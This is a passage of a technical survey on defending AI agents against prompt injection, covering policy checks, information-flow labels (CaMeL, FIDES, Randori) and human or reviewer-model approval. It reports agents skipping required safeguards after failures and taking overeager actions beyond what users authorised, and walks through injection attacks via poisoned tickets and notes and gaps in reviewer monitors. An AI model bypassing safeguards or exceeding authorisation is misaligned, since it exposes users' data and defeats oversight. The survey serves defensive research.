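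Rules are often too narrow for tasks that their authors didn't anticipate. With ActGov's AgentDojo rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, but agents completed only 10.0% of tasks, compared with 60.0% under rules refined on AgentDyn itself. In the reverse test, agents completed 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks under the AgentDyn rules, compared with 75.5% under AgentDojo's own. Progent, which writes a new policy for each request, did better than these transferred rules on both benchmarks. Refining fixed rules is practical for a company with a few stable workflows, but a general assistant probably needs some rules that adapt to the request.

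ActGov refines its rules using ordinary tasks that they wrongly blocked, then has the solver check the new version. ToolFence instead lets its reviewer add missing permissions during the task. Without these additions, the Llama agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack on ASB, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no defence. The additions hardly affected attack success on ASB. But on AgentLAB, attackers spread instructions over several records until a harmful action looked like a necessary step, and the reviewer sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

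A deployer can also catch overly narrow rules early by running a new policy for a week without enforcing it and checking the log for ordinary calls it would have denied.

### Calls that change meaning before they run

A policy check examines the text of a call, but the call's effect depends on the software that carries it out. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, show that this software can change while a call waits for approval or a retry.

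One example involves GitHub's MCP server. If a call to create a repository doesn't specify privacy, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. Suppose an agent sees the version 1.4 definition and correctly leaves out the privacy setting. While the call waits for approval, an operator rolls the server back to version 1.3. The approved call then creates a public repository, even though the call itself is unchanged.

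Kim and Kang reproduced this with OpenAI's hosted model GPT-5.6 Sol and a tool they built for the test. They changed the tool's default recipient while calls were waiting, and all 12 calls took effect with the new default. Comparing hashes of tool definitions doesn't catch every such case. Two releases of DBHub, a database server, had the same relevant definition, but the older one let a certain call change the database even in read-only mode.

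The proposed remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the version of the tool that the model saw when it formed the call. The host also stores the effects that the call is allowed to have, such as creating a private repository. Another version can run the call only after an analysis of its source code shows that its effects stay within those limits. The host must choose this replacement version when the model forms the call, and switching to a different one later requires a new call.

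The researchers compared four approaches on six waiting calls, three of which would have made a repository public under the other version. Their method completed the three safe calls and blocked the rest. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six, as did rejecting the other version outright. Approving the other version for every call completed all six but made three repositories public.

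The method requires experts to describe how each tool's source code produces its effects. Four such descriptions covered 29 of 32 releases without changes, and the other three needed a person's attention. A rule that denies the call unless it explicitly sets the repository to private would fix the GitHub problem with less work, since both versions respect that setting. This rule wouldn't help with DBHub, where no argument was missing.

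Permission can also change between planning a call and running it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, scripted 112 operations whose authorisation changed or became unavailable after planning, for example because someone revoked it. A system that relied on the earlier authorisation rejected none of them, but the same system rejected all 112 when it checked the current authorisation just before each operation.

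### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

A policy check that considers each call separately will let a coding agent read a file of passwords and then contact a website, because the agent may have good reason to do either. Together, the two calls may leak the passwords. Microsoft's toolkit had this limitation in April 2026, when the company planned to add rules for whole sequences of calls and a way for agents to declare their plans in advance.

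The history *h* in the policy function lets a rule depend on the agent's earlier actions. AIRGuard records these actions and becomes stricter when they match a known pattern, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network, or writing a script and then running it. ToolFence limits how often, and at which stage of the task, the agent can use a permission.

These limits work best against sequences that someone has anticipated. ToolFence still allowed 29.4% of the AgentLAB attacks, in which the harmful action comes only after several legitimate steps. A pattern can also match innocent behaviour, since the coding agent may need a password to log in to the website it contacts. Distinguishing such a login from an attack requires labels that follow the data, so that the rule can check whether the password is going to the right place.

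### Workarounds after a blocked step

An agent that can't reach its goal one way often tries another. Progent's default error message encourages this: "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task." That is safe if the policy check covers every alternative. If the agent has an unguarded shell, the message may lead the agent to use it.

Ma and colleagues studied what agents do when a safeguard fails. For example, an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, but the scanning service is down. The agent might find another scanner or upload the report without a scan. A policy check denies a call on purpose rather than breaking down, but in both cases the agent receives an error and has to decide what to do next.

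The researchers ran seven models on 12 tasks involving files, uploads and databases. When they disabled the safeguard, the agent dropped a protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). With faults at random points, this happened in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%), partly because fewer of those faults hit a safeguard. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed the missing protection. Even when everything worked, a third of the runs lacked a required protection.

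In a further experiment, a verification tool gave agents authentic evidence that the safeguard had failed, but in 68 runs they still went ahead with unprotected operations.

The proposed fix ties each requirement to the action instead of to the usual sequence of steps. An upload needs a valid scan of the exact file and current permission for the destination, whichever tool the agent uses. If the file changes after the scan, the agent has to scan it again. Code outside the model checks these conditions immediately before the upload.

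In a separate set of 864 runs with four models, all 97 violations occurred in runs without this enforcement. A check that covers every route should produce this result, so its effect on useful work is more informative. When the safeguard failed and the system only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When the system also listed the missing conditions and ways to meet them, the model safely completed 21 of 33. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while Qwen Plus gained less.

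When the check denies a query about another customer, the shop could use the error message to tell the agent that this ticket gives access only to customer 20731's orders and that a staff member can handle anything else. The agent then has a permitted way to finish and less reason to look for another.

Error messages don't close the unguarded routes. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that sends local tools, plugins, MCP servers and auxiliary agents through the same permission layer, though it claims no formal safety guarantee. Even such a layer checks only the command that starts a program, so it can't apply its rules to what the program does next.

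## Tracking which data may influence an action

A policy check on an outgoing email has the recipient's address but no record of where the address came from. The user may have typed it, or the model may have copied it from a poisoned ticket. Information-flow control keeps that record by attaching labels to data, updating them as the agent computes new values, and checking them before a tool call runs. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s for systems that handle secrets.

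### How labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records who could have written a value and, in its simplest form, is either trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may read the value, for example as a list of people.

When the agent computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the result takes the more restrictive combination:

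```
integrity(z) = untrusted if x or y is untrusted, otherwise trusted
readers(z)   = the people in both readers(x) and readers(y)
```

A language model's output also takes the combined label of everything the model read, because nobody can reliably tell which passages in the context influenced the output.

### Two tests for a call

The first test is for integrity. If a tool has serious effects, the decision to call it and every argument that the policy marks as sensitive must come from a trusted context. An email's recipient is usually sensitive, but its body may not be.

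The second test concerns confidentiality. Everyone who will receive the data must be among its permitted readers.

Requiring a call to pass both tests gives the strongest protection, but some policies require only one for outgoing messages. If only the integrity test is required, an agent can send data to someone outside the list of readers, but only when the decision to send it came from trusted text, so the user probably intended it. If only the confidentiality test is required, planted text can still trigger a message, but only to people who were already allowed to read the data in it.

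Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks the agent to email the warehouse manager a summary of ticket T-4822, and to email Dana a copy of her order record. The shop has given the agent a general `send_email` tool for such jobs. An attacker, customer 20731, wrote the ticket, which tells the agent to send Dana's record to another address. The staff member's request is trusted and contains nothing secret. The other values have these labels:

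| Value | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the ticket | Untrusted | Staff, customer 20731 |
| Summary of the ticket | Untrusted | Staff, customer 20731 |
| Address in the ticket | Untrusted | Staff, customer 20731 |
| Dana's order record | Trusted | Staff, Dana |
| Dana's address in the database | Trusted | Staff, Dana |

The policy treats the recipient as sensitive but not the body:

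| Proposed email | Integrity test | Confidentiality test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to the manager | Pass, because the request named the manager | Pass, because the manager is on the staff | Allow |
| Record to Dana's address in the database | Pass | Pass | Allow |
| Record to the address in the ticket | Fail, because the ticket supplied the address | Fail, because its owner may not read the record | Deny |

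The ticket can therefore supply the text of the summary but can't determine where a customer record goes. The confidentiality test also catches the mix-up between the two Danas, since neither may read the other's record.

The first column of tests causes a problem for an ordinary agent, which reads the ticket before it proposes the emails. After that, its whole context is untrusted, and so is every decision it makes, including the two legitimate ones. When Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

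### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

To keep untrusted content from influencing an agent's decisions, developers can divide the work between two models, as Simon Willison proposed in April 2023 (*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*). A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but can't call tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, and the privileged model refers to the variable by name. For example, it can tell the program to email `summary_1` to the manager without reading the summary.

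*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that the separation protects the control flow (which calls run, in what order and under what conditions) but not the data flow, because planted text can still change what the quarantined model returns.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model produces a correct plan, which is to look up the address and send the document there. But if an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the agent will then send the document to the attacker. Labels can catch this, because an address taken from an untrusted file is also labelled untrusted.

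### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers combined the two ideas in CaMeL, which they published in 2025. Its privileged model writes a complete plan, in a restricted form of the programming language Python, before the agent reads any outside data. For the shop's request, the plan might look like this:

```python
ticket = read_ticket("T-4822")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this ticket", ticket)
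send_email(to="manager@example.com", body=summary)

record = query_database(20417)
send_email(to=record.email, body=record)
```

A custom interpreter runs the plan one step at a time and makes the tool calls itself. It tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes these tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, on to anything computed from that value. In this plan, `summary` inherits the tags of `ticket`. The quarantined model has to return its answer in a form the plan specifies, such as an email address.

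Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy written as an ordinary Python function. In outline, the shop's policy might be:

```python
def check_send_email(to, body):
    if not trusted(to):
        return deny("The recipient came from an untrusted source")
    if not may_read(to, body):
        return deny("The recipient may not read this data")
    return allow
```

A deployer can also have the system prompt the user about an unfamiliar recipient instead of refusing. The design can also protect privacy. The privileged model needs only the request, so a company could plan with a powerful hosted model and run a smaller quarantined model on its own machines. The hosted model's provider would then never receive the tickets or the customer records.

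#### Results for CaMeL

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo in the original evaluation, with comparable task performance. Later tests found a larger drop in performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models, first without its policies and then with them.

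| CaMeL on banking tasks | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Tasks completed, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Successful attacks, policies off | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| Successful attacks, policies on | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped about 99% of these attacks by itself. The policies stopped the rest but roughly halved the number of completed tasks. They are still worth having. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack required a step that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain, so writing the plan in advance was enough to stop nearly all of these attacks. An attacker who knew the design would instead target the arguments of calls that the plan does contain, as in Bob's case.

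CaMeL is also slow. In a timing test by Li and colleagues, it took 12.95 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 1.63 times for their own ToolFence.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced, chooses one action at a time instead of writing a whole plan. Its context starts out trusted. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores that data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the planning model might read a ticket's number and date but not the customer's message.

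The planner can then pass the variable to another tool, query a quarantined model about its contents, or expand it. Expanding a variable puts its text into the planner's context, which becomes untrusted. The agent can continue, but the integrity test will block serious actions from that point. CaMeL's planner can't expand variables, because its plan can't depend on what the tools return.

Some tasks need only a little information from untrusted text. If the shop wants its agent to forward refund requests to the accounts department, the steps might be:

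1. The agent reads the ticket, and FIDES hides the customer's message in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the message requests a refund, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. FIDES labels the answer as untrusted but also records that it is a yes-or-no value.
4. The policy permits the planner to act on untrusted values of that type, so the planner reads the answer and forwards the ticket.

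The attacker can make the quarantined model give the wrong answer but can't fit an instruction into a yes or no. A choice among *n* fixed options gives the attacker at most log₂ *n* bits of influence, or 3 bits for eight categories. A free-text answer has no such limit, so FIDES ranks types by how much information they can carry and lets policies depend on the type.

#### Results for FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, though without the restricted answer types, which few of the tasks needed. With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. FIDES without its policy checks allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner from expanding a poisoned variable and acting on it. With the checks, none succeeded. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three, which the researchers examined and judged not to be real violations.)

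The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

| Tasks | No defence | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables recovered much of the performance lost to the checks, except on travel tasks. There, the policy let many tools run in an untrusted context as long as they revealed nothing, so an ordinary agent could use them freely. GPT-4o, meanwhile, often mishandled FIDES's variables. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled them better and raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

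### Improvements in 2026

#### Planning around the policies

The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies, so it may expand a variable unnecessarily and have its next action blocked. Microsoft's Prudentia, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), gives the planner each tool's requirements and makes it justify an expansion before carrying it out. The planner can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

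Kolluri and colleagues argue that the number of completed tasks is the wrong measure on its own. Deployers of ordinary agents often require a person to approve every serious action, and an agent with labels has to ask only when a call fails a test. The researchers therefore counted how many tasks each agent could finish without any approval. The results with GPT-5 on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Completed without approval | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
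|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every serious action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The last column gives the average per run of the whole benchmark, counting only tasks that the agent completed. By this measure, labels save work for the user as well as preventing attacks. The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approval than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%). Prudentia also costs more to run, at an estimated 3.9 cents or so per banking task with GPT-4o, according to the researchers, compared with 0.4 cents for an ordinary agent with labels.

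#### Proofs about the whole system

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in a small programming language whose interpreter tracks labels through every operation. They proved its security properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Randori's planner can endorse untrusted data in its plan, but only before it reads any. It tests the plan on simulated data first, because a failed attempt on real data would leave its context untrusted for the next attempt.

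On the banking tasks, Randori completed 75% with GPT-5.2 and 64.6% with MiMo-v2.5, about twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both involved the same task, in which the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file and the attacker had replaced the file. Garby and colleagues also tested two of the models without endorsements. No attack succeeded, but completion fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points.

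#### Checking the plan in advance

CaMeL checks each call just before it runs, so it may find a problem only after earlier calls have taken effect. Because CaMeL's plan exists before any tool runs, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) can check the plan in advance. It translates the plan into a model of all the paths it could take and checks them against rules about the whole sequence of calls. One rule might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. Another might require the agent to eventually close every incident ticket it opens. Checking calls one at a time doesn't work for the second rule, because no single call breaks it.

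If a path violates a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner, which tries to repair the plan. The check treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also can't replace CaMeL's checks during the run, since some labels depend on data the agent hasn't read yet.

#### Several agents and hidden secrets

Labels can disappear when one agent gives work to another. If a planner writes a customer's words into an instruction for a second agent, that agent receives them as part of a trusted request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL so that agents pass such data separately from the instruction, with its labels attached.

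*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) stores sensitive data in a gateway and gives the agent only a reference number and a short summary. Another program fetches the data only when it carries out an approved request. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. The summaries deliberately release some information and can include up to 512 characters from a text field, so the agent may still read part of a planted instruction.

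### What the guarantees cover

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES has a property called explicit secrecy, which means that the agent's tool calls don't copy secrets into public places. Suppose the shop has two versions of its database that differ only in their secrets, and the agent makes the same sequence of tool calls on both. An outsider who can observe only public data will see the same data in both cases.

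The property does not cover what an outsider can learn from the agent's sequence of actions. If the agent emails a supplier only when a customer's balance is high, the supplier learns something about the balance by receiving the email, whatever it says. Preventing this would mean forbidding most visible actions after the agent had read a secret, so Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee. Their proof also excludes clues such as timing.

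CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in how it tracks labels. When a plan inserts an untrusted value into a text template, the result can count as trusted. CaMeL also updates labels only on the branch of a plan that runs. If a secret causes the plan to skip a branch that would have changed a variable, the unchanged variable can reveal the secret without carrying its label. These gaps are probably hard to exploit while attackers can't write the plan, but deployers shouldn't assume that CaMeL tracks every flow.

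Randori's proof covers both cases and applies to any plan the model writes. Secrets can affect public results only through whether the program finishes. Endorsing untrusted data doesn't weaken this protection, because it changes only the integrity label. The proof assumes that all data sources are part of the program, but the shop's agent relies on outside services.

The guarantees for CaMeL and FIDES rest on several assumptions:

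- The user's request, the planning model and the tools' code and descriptions are trustworthy.
- Every piece of outside data enters with the correct label.
- The policies describe what the deployer wants to forbid.
- No tool call bypasses the checks.

The first assumption excludes tool poisoning, so deployers who use labels still need to check tool definitions. They also need some protection against ordinary mistakes, because an agent that misunderstands a trusted request can delete the wrong record without breaking any rule about data.

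### Tasks whose plan depends on untrusted text

Labels work best when the user's request determines what to do and outside text only fills in the content. In many requests, though, the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues put 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks in this category, compared with 5% of the office tasks. FIDES failed many of the banking tasks by design, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file that an attacker could have edited.

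In the ActGov paper, Zhang and colleagues object to fixed plans because an agent often learns the legitimate target of an action only while it is working, and a strict boundary between plan and data also stops the agent from acting on what it learns. Li and colleagues give the example of logging in to a website that emails a one-time code and tells the user where to enter it. The agent has to follow the website's directions to finish the task.

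A planner may also write a plan that bypasses the separation. In one of the CaMeL runs with policies off, the user had asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so the attacker could choose the actions through the file. The plan did what the user asked, so only the policies could have stopped it.

Endorsement solves this problem only if the user notices anything wrong. A user who endorses an email listing ten jobs without noticing an eleventh that an attacker added has approved the eleventh too.

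### Labels that spread

Combining labels can only make them more restrictive. If the shop's agent writes a report that draws on both Dana's record and the attacker's ticket, only the staff may read the report, even if the sentence about Dana's parcel contains nothing from the ticket. An agent that works for weeks and keeps notes will collect data that fewer and fewer people may read, and much of it will be untrusted.

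Developers can limit how far labels spread by labelling individual fields, as FIDES does, or by starting a separate context for each job. Some researchers try to identify which passages influenced a model's answer and combine only those passages' labels. This permits more actions, but an attack could get through in a passage that the method wrongly leaves out. *APPA* (2026) keeps the strict rule of combining every passage's labels and, when a check blocks a call, searches for a way to continue that the policies allow.

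### False data that stays within the rules

An attacker who can't change the plan can still put false claims in the data. If they write in a ticket that a parcel never arrived, the agent may repeat this in its summary, and a manager may approve a refund. The summary is correctly labeled as untrusted, but the manager still has to decide whether to believe it. Planted text could also make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which would hide a complaint. A stricter policy could require the body of the email to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of tickets.

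Two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the agent made a payment following the instructions in an altered document, the same kind of attack that succeeded against Randori. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's text, which AgentDojo counted as a success. Information-flow control can't prevent such attacks without forbidding the task, because the user asked the agent to use the document or the reviews.

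### The work of labelling real systems

AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but no attack could arrive through a field they had wrongly trusted. A deployer doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. To be safe, the shop would have to treat customer names, delivery notes and attachment titles as untrusted, and its agent would probably complete fewer tasks than the benchmark suggests.

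Confidentiality labels are no easier to assign. The researchers treated an email's sender and recipients as its only permitted readers, although someone may have shared it more widely. A company's shared folders may be open to far more people than they should be, and labels copied from those permissions will repeat the error. Costa and colleagues say a company could relabel a document as trusted once a scanner finds no planted instructions in it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

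Someone also has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. CaMeL's developers list this among its main limitations, along with the risk that users asked too many questions will approve everything. Willison called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, but he was uneasy about leaving such policies to users and hoped for well-chosen defaults. The shop can manage with a few labels because it has three narrow tools and a ticket system that identifies each customer. A general assistant with access to someone's whole mailbox has no such system for identifying which senders to trust.

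## Reviewer models and human approval

Rules and labels leave some calls undecided. For example, when the support agent tries to send a second reply on one ticket, the shop's policy check escalates the call. A person usually approves or refuses such calls. Since spring 2026, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex have also been able to send them to a reviewer model, a second model that judges a proposed action before it runs. People and reviewer models both let some harmful actions through, and researchers have begun to measure how often.

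### Why people approve too readily

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But many users also avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

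Repetition is one reason for inattention. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes evidence that people's brains and behaviour respond less to a security warning the more often they see it.

Reviewers may also miss dangerous commands because they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of visual targets when half the searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and it is hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Reading a command is not a visual search, so these rates don't carry over directly, but someone who has approved hundreds of harmless commands has little reason to expect a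 dangerous one.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust. A tool that infers what users want from their past approvals could therefore be wrong.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers much more careful about approving agent actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. The answers are self-reported and the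 sample isn't representative, but the results don't suggest that warning developers about incidents is enough.

### What the prompt shows

A person who reads every approval prompt can still make the wrong decision if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files, with some reports involving both.

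*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much improving the prompts helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong on its own, because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

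The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
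| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers with the ordinary prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The session was short and unsafe requests were common, so fatigue and rarity can't explain those approvals, and missing information must account for much of the problem. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last two versions differed by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse.

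Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take nearly two hours, so a company can use better prompts only if it sends few of them. When the shop's policy check escalates a second reply, the prompt could show both replies side by side, with the customer's name taken from the ticket system. Reviewing such prompts is practical for 20 replies a day but not for every database query.

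### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared its reviewer model directly with people before making it the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study and worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

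The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked it 937 times (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other missed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the reviewer model and human approval would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the reviewer alone. A deployer therefore gains little by adding a person who answers every prompt the way people usually do.

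Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 prompts. The reviewer model's rate did not change. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who saw more prompts may have differed in other ways. Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result.

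The difference between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance. How well it applies to ordinary work is less clear, for several reasons:

- The testers had nothing of their own to lose. They may have assumed that a command in a test environment was harmless, and a developer with a live database might be more careful.
- The planted command replaced an ordinary one, so it probably had little to do with what the tester had requested. That makes it easy for a reviewer that compares actions with requests. An agent's real mistakes usually look like part of the task.
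- The study gives no false-alarm rate. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.
- Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% depends heavily on which ones it chose.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify the new default. Willison agreed that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but pointed to the 11% of commands that the reviewer allowed and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

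Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the reviewer. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose between manual approval and the reviewer, and may have used each for different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall.

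### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's reviewer is part of auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced in March as a research preview. In August it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and the product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describe the following steps:

1. A probe scans each tool result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the probe adds a warning to the context.
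2. When the agent proposes a call, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules. It ignores very broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because they would let almost anything bypass the reviewer.
3. Read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder go ahead without review.
4. Most other calls go to the reviewer model, which first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
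5. If this fast filter flags the call, the model looks at the same information again and reasons before it decides.
6. If the reviewer blocks the call, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user again.

Suppose a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a project's code, and the agent proposes to delete some it found on the company's shared server. Under Anthropic's criteria, the reviewer should block the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. Anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

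#### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or reasoning. An agent trying to finish a task might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a reviewer that read this might accept the claim.

Claude Code also withholds tool results from the reviewer model, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. If a poisoned page causes the agent to try to send passwords to an outside server, the reviewer receives only the user's request and the attempted call, which are enough for it to block the call.

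Anthropic tried giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and tool results. When it read only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Withholding results also removes useful evidence. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. Anthropic accepts this in return for better protection against planted text.

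That protection is incomplete because an attacker who can change a project's CLAUDE.md can add text that the reviewer will read, and an agent that has read a poisoned page may copy some of the page's wording into a tool call.

### What Anthropic's error rates mean

Anthropic published the following error rates in March 2026. A false alarm is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a miss is a harmful action that it allows.

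| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some harmful actions that the fast filter had correctly flagged. A company that handles very sensitive data might prefer to use the fast filter alone, which is stricter, and accept one false alarm in every 12 harmless actions.

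The 0.4% false-alarm rate measures how often the reviewer blocks harmless actions, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 0%. The rate still matters for safety, because people turn off reviewers that interrupt them too often. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and ten harmful ones. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer would block about 40 harmless actions and eight harmful ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. With the fast filter alone, almost 99% of blocks would be mistakes.

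**17% of overeager actions missed.** An overeager action is one that an agent takes to help the user but that goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number", though it comes from only 52 cases, of which the reviewer missed about nine. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval for the underlying rate, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96:

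```
interval = (p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

p = 9/52 = 0.173
interval = 0.196 ± 0.102, or about 9% to 30%
```

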